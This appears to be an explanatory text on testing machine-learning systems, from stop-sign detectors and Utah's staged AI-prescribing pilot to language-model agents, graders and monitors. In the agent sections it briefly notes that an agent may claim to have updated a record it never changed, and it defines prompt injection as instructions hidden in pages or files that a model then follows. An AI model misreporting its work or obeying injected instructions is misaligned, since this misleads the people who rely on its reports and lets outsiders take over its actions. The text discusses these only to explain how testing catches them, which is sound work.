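Training can take days, so tests of the training code run only a small part of it. The simplest test feeds random input to the model and trains it for a single step, which catches many mistakes in using programming libraries. Another trains for a few steps and checks that the error falls. The DeepChem developers used a third, which trains the model on a handful of pictures until it memorises them, to show that it can learn. A fourth interrupts training and checks that it can resume from the last saved state. None of these tests would detect wrongly labelled pictures.

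Developers also compare new results with stored reference outputs, often called golden files. Breck and colleagues advise against this for training code because training is partly random, so the result can change when nothing is wrong, and a failed comparison reveals little about the cause. Developers then tend to replace the stored file without investigating. The method works better once training has finished. If an engineer rewrites the program that draws boxes on the screen, an unchanged detector should still produce exactly the same boxes for 100 stored frames.

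The software that prepares pictures for training may differ from the software that prepares them in the car. Suppose the training program shrinks each frame slowly and accurately, while the car uses a faster method that blurs thin edges. The detector then receives pictures with blurrier thin edges than the pictures it learned from, and an accuracy test that uses the training program's pictures won't reveal the problem. To find such differences, engineers can save raw frames from cars, put them through both programs and check that the results are identical, pixel by pixel. If the car can't run the slower method in time, the team should train and test the detector with the faster one.

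Breck and colleagues found that this mismatch, which they call training/serving skew, had caused problems for many Google teams, yet few tested for it. Few also tested the whole pipeline, from collecting data to installing the model. Those that did often left out training, partly because it consisted of loose scripts and manual steps. Running the pipeline automatically on a small dataset would show whether each step passes the right files to the next.

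### Scoring a team with the ML Test Score

The checklist has four sections of seven tests, on data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. Suppose the sign detector's developers have these results:

| Section | Automated tests | Manual tests | Points |
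|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Model | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Their score is 1.5, which means they have made a first attempt at preparing the system for live use but may need to invest more. Automating the remaining model tests would not change the score. Two more automated monitoring tests would raise it to 3.5, which Breck and colleagues call "appropriate for mission-critical systems".

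That description is too favorable for a system that can kill someone. The developers could score 3.5 without testing for skew or checking accuracy separately at night, because a check that the team can add new inputs quickly counts as much as a check on performance in important groups, or any other test. The score also measures only whether tests exist, not how strict their pass marks are. The checklist came mainly from online services such as ad-click prediction, where models are retrained continuously.

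The checklist of tests is more useful as a list of questions. When Google engineers went through it with 36 teams, one team found that a thousand-line file creating its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to one country. No test on the checklist was used by more than 80% of the teams, even though Google has a strong testing culture. Several teams had assumed that a larger team supplying their data, or running the service that used their model, would notice any problem.

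### Retesting the model on the car's computer

Under aviation guidance, developers should check that rounding a model's numbers to suit a smaller processor has not degraded the model. If the numbers in one layer lie between −1 and 1 and each is stored in 8 bits, each can take one of 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes it by up to 0.004. Millions of these small changes mostly cancel out, but for some pictures they do not.

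Suppose engineers run the same 10,000 frames through the original detector and the converted one. The original finds the sign in 9,700 frames and the converted one in 9,690. The totals differ by only ten, but the converted detector may have missed 60 signs that the original found, and found 50 that the original missed. If 45 of the 60 come from a group of 500 frames of distant signs at night, and none of the 50 do, detection in that group has fallen by nine percentage points. The converted detector therefore has to meet the pass mark for each condition again.

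The test should use the actual processor, with the car's other programs running and the computer as hot as it would get on a summer day. Engineers need to measure the slowest frames as well as the average. If the detector usually takes 45 milliseconds but occasionally takes 150, it breaks the 62-millisecond limit, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres during the slow frame. Engineers also need to check that the installed software can load the new model. Breck and colleagues describe how a model trained with newer code may depend on an operation that an older server does not have.

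### From simulation to the test track

A detector can meet all its requirements in a car that still fails to stop, for example because the decision software waits too long for confirmation. To find such faults, engineers test the complete system in driving scenarios. Examples from the National Academies include turning right across a crosswalk and merging onto an expressway, with different weather and parked vehicles. For a stop sign, engineers might vary the car's speed, the distance at which the sign becomes visible, the rain and the gap to the car behind. The car would pass if it stopped before the line without braking so hard that the driver behind could not react.

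Replaying recorded video is the easiest way to start, but if the decision software brakes, the next frame still shows the road from the position of the car that filmed it. A closed-loop simulator calculates the car's new position after each decision and draws the next frame from there, so engineers can see whether the car stops.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the car's real computer to the simulator, which sends it camera signals and receives its braking commands. This reveals delays that a simulation on an office computer leaves out. If the signals take 200 milliseconds longer than the designers assumed, a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres before it starts to brake.

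Trials on a closed course add real brakes, tyres, sunlight and rain. The trials are slow, and testers can't safely reproduce every collision, so testers need to choose scenarios carefully. They should include scenarios that the car failed in simulation, scenarios that it only just passed, and some chosen at random. Without the random ones, testers would learn little about mistakes in scenarios that the car passed easily in simulation.

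### Checking the simulator against real trials

The National Academies list the difference between simulated and real data as a cause of errors, but its size depends on the simulator, so each team has to measure its own. The team runs a set of scenarios in simulation, records the predictions, repeats the same scenarios on the track and compares the results. The following figures are invented:

| Result in simulation | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
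|---|---|---|
| Passed | 38 | 2 |
| Failed | 4 | 6 |

The simulator was right in 44 of 50 scenarios, or 88%, but it missed two of the eight real failures. Overall agreement is a poor measure, because a simulator that predicted a pass every time would have been right in 84% of scenarios and missed all eight failures. The four false failures created some extra work for the team, but the two false passes could put an unsafe car on the road. Because the sample is small, with two failures in 40 predicted passes, the true share of predicted passes that are really failures could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

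Testers can learn more by comparing measurements from simulation and the track as well as passes and failures. If the detector first recognises a sign at 74 metres in simulation but at 61 metres on the track, the simulated pictures are probably too clear, even if the car stopped in time both times. Testers also need to compare processing speed, since the detector that Mishra and colleagues built ran half as fast in a car as on recorded video. Each comparison applies only to the conditions tested. A simulator that predicts dry daytime trials well may still draw rain badly, and a change to its graphics makes earlier comparisons out of date.

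### Running unseen beside the existing process

In shadow mode, a new model runs on live inputs but nothing acts on its outputs. For example, a stop-sign detector can run in a car without being connected to the brakes. Engineers examine the cases where the detector and the driver disagreed, such as when the driver stopped at a sign that the detector did not report. If a car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, 6,000 miles would provide 3,000 encounters, though a commuter's car would pass many of the same signs twice a day.

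Someone also has to check a random sample of the agreements, because both may have missed a sign hidden behind a lorry. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the car had obeyed the detector. If the detector reports a sign that isn't there, engineers can count the mistake, but they need a simulator to find out whether obeying the detector would have caused a rear-end collision.

Hospitals can do the same by calculating a patient's risk without showing it to the staff. Test results are harder to interpret after the model goes live, because doctors who see the warnings treat some patients earlier, and a patient who recovers may look like a false alarm.

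### Staged release: Utah's acne prescriptions

A company can then let the model act on a few cases under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. A one-year pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 does this with an app from Nolla Health. The app uses photographs and a questionnaire to prescribe preapproved topical treatments to adults with mild or moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

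Reports differ on the details. The company says in Lund's (2026) *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the third-stage review covers 10% of prescriptions each month. The company's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 instead of 500.

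If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of about 3% for the app's error rate, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physicians notice every error, later patients resemble the first ones and the company does not change the model. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier Utah pilot, for repeat prescriptions, in which physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the limit would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

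According to Lund, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. If physicians disagree with the app in five of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. If the true rate of agreement is 96% and the state judges exactly 100 cases, the app has about a 79% chance of reaching 95%. If the true rate is 92%, the chance is about 18%.

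Two dermatologists may prefer different creams, so a disagreement isn't always an error. Agreement can also be misleadingly high if physicians see the app's choice before making their own. The company could have some physicians write a prescription before they see the app's, then compare the two.

Meeting the target for adverse events is weak evidence about rare harm. If the treatments caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. In the first stage, a physician can also stop a bad prescription before it does harm, so an absence of injuries is evidence only for the safety of the app and the physicians together.

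In the third stage, uncommon mistakes may go unnoticed for some time. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Nolla also promises that a physician will review every case that involves a side effect or that the app refers to its clinicians, which should catch errors that patients notice. These reviews won't cover a patient who quietly stops using a cream that doesn't work.

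Someone outside the company must be able to refuse the next stage. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any change to the proposal requires written approval signed by all parties. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the app causes. The agreement also says that the state is not endorsing the technology. Utah officials receive monthly reports on the number of patients and their outcomes, according to KSL.

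Utah lawmakers are considering permanent rules for systems like this. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from 24 November under which a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of the acne pilot meets that definition.

A staged release suits acne treatment because a physician has time to correct a prescription, and most mistakes with a cream are reversible. When a car misses a stop sign, a supervisor has only a second or two to react. For cars, the closest safe equivalent to Utah's first stage is shadow mode, in which the driver makes every decision. A safety driver who only watches the car is a weaker safeguard, as the Uber crash showed.

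### Runtime monitors and their errors

A monitor in the car has to detect when the detector is no longer reliable. The National Academies distinguish two kinds of monitor. An operating-domain detector checks whether the car is still in the conditions for which engineers designed it. It might use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to look for fog. A novelty detector looks for things unlike those in the training data, which can appear even in permitted conditions. Both may rely on learned models and make mistakes.

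A novelty detector compares the network's internal description of a new object with its descriptions of familiar ones. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task. If every stop sign in the training data was a painted metal plate, the network may have learned nothing about materials. It could then describe a glowing electronic sign the same way as a painted one, and the novelty detector would not detect the difference.

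Engineers can estimate how reliably a monitor flags unfamiliar signs by leaving ten types of sign out of the training data and counting how many it flags. They can repeat the test with more or fewer unfamiliar types in the monitor's own training to see whether its error rate is still falling as types are added. The estimate holds only if the unfamiliar inputs the system meets later resemble the ones the engineers chose.

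Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a car is outside its permitted conditions for 100 of every 100,000 minutes. If a monitor recognises 99% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, it produces 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more of the dangerous minutes.

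The harm from a false alarm depends on what the car does next. If it stops dead on a motorway, the monitor may create more danger than it prevents. When the system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest a milder response, such as slowing down and moving closer so that the camera gets a better view. At night the car could also turn up its headlights. Engineers need to test these responses on the track along with the alarm.

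They also need to test the monitor on frames where the detector fails. A monitor that catches 90% of bad frames overall may catch a much smaller share when the lens is dirty, because both programs depend on the same camera.

### Drift alarms after release

A runtime monitor reacts within seconds, while a drift alarm detects gradual changes across many cars. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles a day and usually reports 5,000 stop signs. With only random variation, the daily count would stay within about 210 of 5,000 on all but three days in a thousand. If the detector began to miss another 2% of signs, the daily count would fall by 100, too little to trigger an alarm set at 210. Over a week, the count would fall by 700 out of 35,000. The corresponding weekly limit is about 560, so a weekly alarm would probably catch the change.

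A team that watched 100 measures this way would get about two false alarms a week even if nothing had changed. Real counts vary more than this because cars take different routes. A count might fall only because the fleet drove more on motorways. Comparing the reported signs with a map of each route removes most of the variation caused by routes.

Whether the team can measure accuracy directly depends on how soon it learns the right answers. An advertising service knows within minutes whether someone clicked. For the sign detector, people have to label a random sample of recent frames. Breck and colleagues recommend this and also suggest checking whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy. If 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 used to be correct and now only 80% are, something has changed.

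They also recommend measuring how quickly old models lose accuracy. The maker of the sign detector could run versions from the last three years on this month's labelled frames. If a one-year-old version misses twice as many signs as a new one, the team has a reason to retrain more often.

When monitoring finds a new kind of sign, the National Academies would have engineers collect examples for both training and verification, retrain the model, and change the decision software if the car needs to behave differently. The two sets of examples must come from different signs to avoid leakage.

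### Which tests to repeat after a change

Cannavale and colleagues note that continuous retraining makes it hard to define a stable baseline for tests. A team can keep a baseline by using the same core test set for several versions, adding past failures to a second set, and collecting a third set of fresh frames for each major release. If a new version scores better than the previous one on the core set but not on the fresh frames, the developers have probably fitted it to the core set.

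The tests to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | All requirements in every condition, metamorphic tests, converted model, monitors, simulation and selected track trials |
| New processor or conversion method | Frame-by-frame comparison, every condition, timing, monitors and hardware in the loop |
| New camera or image-processing software | All tests of the retrained detector, using frames from the new equipment |
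| New decision software | Timing, simulation, hardware in the loop and track trials |
| Wider operational design domain | New requirements and data for the added conditions, then the full set of tests there |

Retraining a detector can cause errors in its monitor, even if the monitor hasn't changed. If the new detector scores signs at 0.8 that the old one scored at 0.9, a monitor that raises an alarm below 0.85 will start rejecting correct detections. Engineers then need to set the monitor's threshold again and measure both of its error rates.

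A new version should keep its error below a fixed limit and not do much worse than the previous version. Breck and colleagues give the example of requiring an error below 5% in each group and a rise of less than one percentage point since the last release. A detector whose error rose by 0.9 points at each release would pass the comparison every time, yet be 4.5 points worse after five releases, so the fixed limit is needed. The comparison catches large rises that stay within the limit, such as from 1% to 4.9% on rainy nights. Each group must be large enough to measure a one-point change reliably, because in a group of 200 frames that is only two frames.

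In October 2021, Tesla sent a new test version of its driver-assistance software to some customers' cars. Some of the cars then gave false collision warnings or braked suddenly when there was no danger. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars and knew of no crashes. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, it blamed a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer. Testing the model alone on stored pictures would not have exposed a fault like this, but a hardware-in-the-loop test might have, if it had reproduced the conditions that triggered the fault.

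Tesla returned cars to the previous version within about a day. Breck and colleagues advise teams to practise rollbacks when there is no emergency. The old detector may no longer work with a map format or camera setting that changed with the update, so the team should also run its main tests on the combination of software the car would have after a rollback.

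## Testing language models and agents

A language model learns from huge amounts of text and writes a reply to almost any request. An agent is a program that connects such a model to tools, such as a database or a web browser, and lets the model choose which to use. A wrong reply can mislead someone, but an agent can also delete a file or send a payment before anyone has read its output. A company that rents a language model may not know that the supplier has changed it, and may have no old version to reinstall when an update goes wrong, as a carmaker that trained its own sign detector would.

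*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent from BMW and Amazon Web Services that answers drivers' questions, checks a car's condition and books garage appointments. If a driver tells such an agent that a red brake warning has come on and asks whether to keep driving, a wrong answer could contribute to a crash. This use is therefore safety-critical, even though the agent does not control the brakes.

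### Which earlier steps still apply

The hazard analysis starts from the harm, so it works the same way for any kind of model. Here it might lead to the requirement that the agent tells the driver to stop safely whenever the driver reports a red brake warning, however the driver words it. The company still sets its pass marks beforehand and reports results separately for each group, such as each language. To show that the agent gets fewer than one such message in a thousand wrong, it still needs about 3,000 different messages without an error. Other steps have to change:

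| Earlier step | Change for a language model from a supplier |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Users can type anything, so the team lists the subjects the agent may handle and also tests requests outside them |
| Keeping test data out of training | The buyer cannot inspect the training data, so it writes new questions and keeps them private |
| One correct label for each input | Many replies are acceptable, so testers check for required facts or look at what the agent did |
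| Metamorphic tests | Testers reword a request instead of brightening a picture |
| Neuron coverage and mutants of the model | The buyer cannot see inside the model, but it can plant faults in its own instructions and tools |
| Retesting each new version | The buyer also retests on a schedule, in case the supplier has changed the model unannounced |

### Changes the supplier does not announce

A supplier can change the model, the hidden instructions sent with each request or the filter that blocks certain answers without changing the model name that customers use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and terms of nine suppliers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could keep from changing. One supplier kept the same model name through ten documented releases in 19 months.

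None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking, or that barred competing uses so broadly that they might restrict it. A buyer should therefore read its contract before planning tests. One researcher did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. They considered only public information, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

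Buyers can check for themselves whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities that each model gave to a single piece of text, and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. For suppliers that do not reveal these probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes repeating questions on which a model is almost evenly split between answers, because even a small change to the model will change how often it gives each answer. This costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods. Neither method shows whether a change is harmful, so buyers should run their own tests when they detect a possible change.

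*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests how to organise those tests. The buyer writes down the behaviour it depends on, groups its tests by risk and sets a pass mark for each group. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database programs must pass their tests, every structured output must have the right format and no program may violate a security rule. If any group falls below its mark, someone must review the update before the buyer adopts it. This works only if the buyer can delay the update. Otherwise the buyer needs a fallback, such as switching the agent off and sending drivers to a telephone hotline.

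One paper tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Results varied more between models on structured output than on the other groups of prompts. One model's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent update as a possible cause, but with so few runs, it could equally have been random variation. Chance can also make an unchanged model miss a pass mark. If the model succeeds 96% of the time and must pass at least 95 of 100 tests, it will fail about one time in five. To make such failures rarer, a company needs more tests or a wider margin between the model's usual score and the pass mark.

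Even a planned replacement can require a lot of retesting. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the replacement took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change itself. For 45%, either performance fell and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told Marshall that results depend heavily on the software around the model, so Box tests the two together.

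### Whether the model is right every time

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. They wrote 544 questions, in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the lowest of them scored 80.5%.

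A company can't tell an agent that always handles a safety question correctly from one that usually does unless it asks the question more than once and in different words. Suppose an agent tells a driver with a brake warning to stop in nine runs out of ten. A test that asks once will probably record a pass, and one driver in ten will then get the wrong advice.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for their exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday requests. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam also has no tasks that require tools, in which errors can build up over many steps.

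*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested agents on repeated runs of the same tasks. One agent, based on a Claude Sonnet model, attempted 87 tasks five times each and succeeded in 19.3% of the runs. It completed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success. On a set of 50 tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% depending on the agent, so a team can reduce the problem by choosing a more consistent one.

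If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds at a task with probability p succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often depart from this formula. The formula also fails for a success rate averaged over many tasks. With the Sonnet agent's average of 0.193, it would predict that almost no task succeeds five times in a row (0.193^5), but 13.8% did, because the agent nearly always succeeded at some tasks and never at others. A team therefore has to run each task repeatedly and count the successes.

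Running the same message five times can reveal that an agent is inconsistent, but five correct answers do not establish that it is reliable. An agent that gives the wrong advice in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of getting all five right. By the zero-failure rule, five successes show only that the failure rate on that message is below 45%. Repeating one message also cannot replace testing different messages, just as more frames of one stop sign cannot replace images of other stop signs.

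Long tasks are more likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found in 23,392 runs that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. A team should therefore test conversations as long as the longest it expects.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow further measures from safety engineering. To test an agent's response to faults, they make its tools time out or return errors, then divide its success rate by the rate without faults. If an agent succeeds in 80% of tasks normally and 60% with faults, it scores 0.75. They do the same with reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". For consistency, they calculate the share p of runs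 in which each task succeeds and average

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so the figure is useful only beside the success rate.

They applied these measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. They left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends avoiding combined scores entirely and setting a minimum for each measure before the runs begin.

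### Testing what an agent does

An agent may reply "I have updated your phone number" without having updated it, so testers can compare the database before and after the task. This comparison reveals a missing update, but not whether the agent also read another customer's records. To check that, testers need a trace, a record of every step the agent took, including each request to the model and each use of a tool.

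Kohl and colleagues use traces to test agents automatically. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the test program checks the trace against two assertions, or statements that must be true for the test to pass. The agent must have looked up the customer's record, and it must have called the update tool with the correct customer and the new number. These assertions don't depend on the wording of the agent's reply, so a tester can translate the customer's message into German and reuse them. Testers can also write assertions about forbidden steps, such as changing a record before confirming who the customer is.

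The model's replies vary, which makes it hard to reach a particular point in a conversation. The developers therefore replace the model with a mock, a program that returns prewritten replies. In a second test, the mock greets the driver, requests a diagnosis of the car and reports that everything is fine. The test then switches to the real model, and the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The assertions check that the agent looked for free appointments and booked one for the right purpose.

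A mock of the model costs nothing to run and gives the same reply every time, so a team can run hundreds of tests with it after each change. These tests show whether the surrounding software handles a given reply correctly, but not how often the real model would produce that reply. Kohl and colleagues therefore run many cheap tests of single parts, then tests of parts in combination, and a smaller number of full conversations with the real model. Their tests ran about 96% of the driver agent's code, but that code is only 136 statements long and excludes the model, so the figure is weak evidence about the advice a driver will get.

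They report faster diagnosis of faults but have not compared teams that use the method with teams that do not. Assertions about actions still give the tester a definite right answer, which text output often lacks. A safety-critical team could run each real-model test dozens of times and apply the same assertions to every trace.

### What open-source agent projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), Dai, Openja and colleagues examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars in May 2026. They read documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded where each agent could act, which safeguards limited it, what tests existed and how an ordinary action could lead to harm.

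Safeguards were common. Of the 148 projects in which the agent could run commands on a computer, 93% had some way to require approval or authorisation, and 70% could confine the agent to a restricted area. But a project may not protect every route. For example, it may ask for approval when a person types a request but not when another program sends it. Of the 155 projects in which passwords or access keys could leak, 64% had a mechanism to hide or protect them.

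| Type of test | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection and other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Among the projects that Dai and colleagues judged to need tests for this, 97.8% had none. Tests of behaviour over several steps were missing from 52.4% of the projects judged to need them, and tests of the limits on powerful actions from 39.7%. Dai and colleagues describe all three kinds as much less systematic than conventional tests, but by their own counts only tests for prompt injection are rare. Some tests of limits are quite specific. For example, one browser agent's developers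 check that it cannot open a blocked website by disguising the address.

The study counted a project as having a type of test if it had even one, so the percentages may overstate how well projects with a single weak test are tested. It records what is visible in the code, not whether a safeguard works or a test would catch a fault. Like the earlier counts of open-source tests, it misses tests that developers keep private. The researchers used a language model to help find evidence and checked its finds by hand, but they did not measure how often two reviewers would agree. Coding tools make up a large part of the sample, and the study does not show how makers of medical or automotive agents test their products.

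### Using one model to grade another

Some requirements concern the text itself, such as whether the agent explained the danger of driving with faulty brakes. People can judge this, but running 3,000 messages 20 times each produces 60,000 replies. Many teams therefore have a second language model grade them against written criteria. An older method scores how similar a reply is to a reference answer, but it can give a high score to a reply with the opposite meaning, because "it is safe to drive on" and "it is not safe to drive on" differ by only one word.

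A team needs to test the grader too. Suppose experts read 200 replies without seeing the grader's marks, and judge 180 safe and 20 unsafe:

| Experts' judgment | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 176 | 4 |
| Unsafe | 8 | 12 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 188 replies, or 94%, but it passes 8 of the 20 unsafe ones. The team should set a limit on the share of unsafe replies that pass, as with a simulator's false passes, and not rely on overall agreement. With only 20 examples, the true share could be from about 19% to 64%, so the team should collect more unsafe replies, writing them if necessary. Having two experts mark the same replies independently will expose vague criteria, as it does with picture labels.

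Zheng and colleagues tested language models as graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of this use. When asked to pick the better of two replies, GPT-4 and people agreed 85% of the time if neither called a tie, compared with 81% between two people. But when the researchers swapped the order of the replies in a set of close comparisons, GPT-4 with its standard instructions kept to its choice in only 65% of them. They also found that graders can favour long replies. Today's models are much stronger, but a team can still check its own grader for both problems in an afternoon by reversing the order of the replies and padding bad ones with extra text.

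A grader can make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if both come from the same supplier. If both wrongly classify a warning light as harmless, the grader will pass the wrong advice every time, and repeated runs will not reveal the error. An unannounced update to the grader can also change the scores of an unchanged agent. The team can detect this by regrading the experts' 200 replies before each test. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to decide whether an agent has broken a rule, so their safety scores depend on how accurately that model detects violations.

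### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Good replies in a test do not guarantee better decisions by the people who read them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues measured clinicians' decisions in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI, which supplied the model. The study's tool read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a possible mistake. The clinician made the final decision.

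The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi and compared clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

The comparison measures how the model, the display and the clinicians perform together, which a clinic needs to know before it adopts the tool. The physicians judged written notes, so some of the improvement could be better note-taking. Both organisations also had an interest in a good result. The percentages are relative to the errors clinicians made without the tool, so they do not show how often the tool gave dangerous advice. Checking a requirement on dangerous advice would need a separate count of wrong and missing warnings.

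### Releasing changes on automated results alone

Once a company has automatic tests and a model to grade the results, it can let an agent change a live system without human review whenever the tests pass. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that companies became warier of this between two VentureBeat surveys. Among respondents whose companies used autonomous agents, 75% in July 2026 said they already allowed some such changes or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing them in certain low-risk cases and 24% working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

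The two surveys had separate groups of respondents, all VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. About 16% of the 140 August respondents did not use autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points even before allowing for self-selection. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell among respondents with that authority, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, which is hard to believe of the same companies and suggests that the groups differed in other ways. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many companies still want a person to approve changes, but weak evidence that companies suddenly changed their minds.

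In August, 61% of respondents whose companies tested AI before release said that, within the past year, at least one system had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers. A company with 50 systems is more likely to have had such a failure than a company with one, so this is not the failure rate of tested systems. It is still a good reason to let automated tests reject changes to a safety-critical agent but leave approval to a person. That person should see the final score, the traces of failed runs, and how the grader's scores compared with experts' scores.
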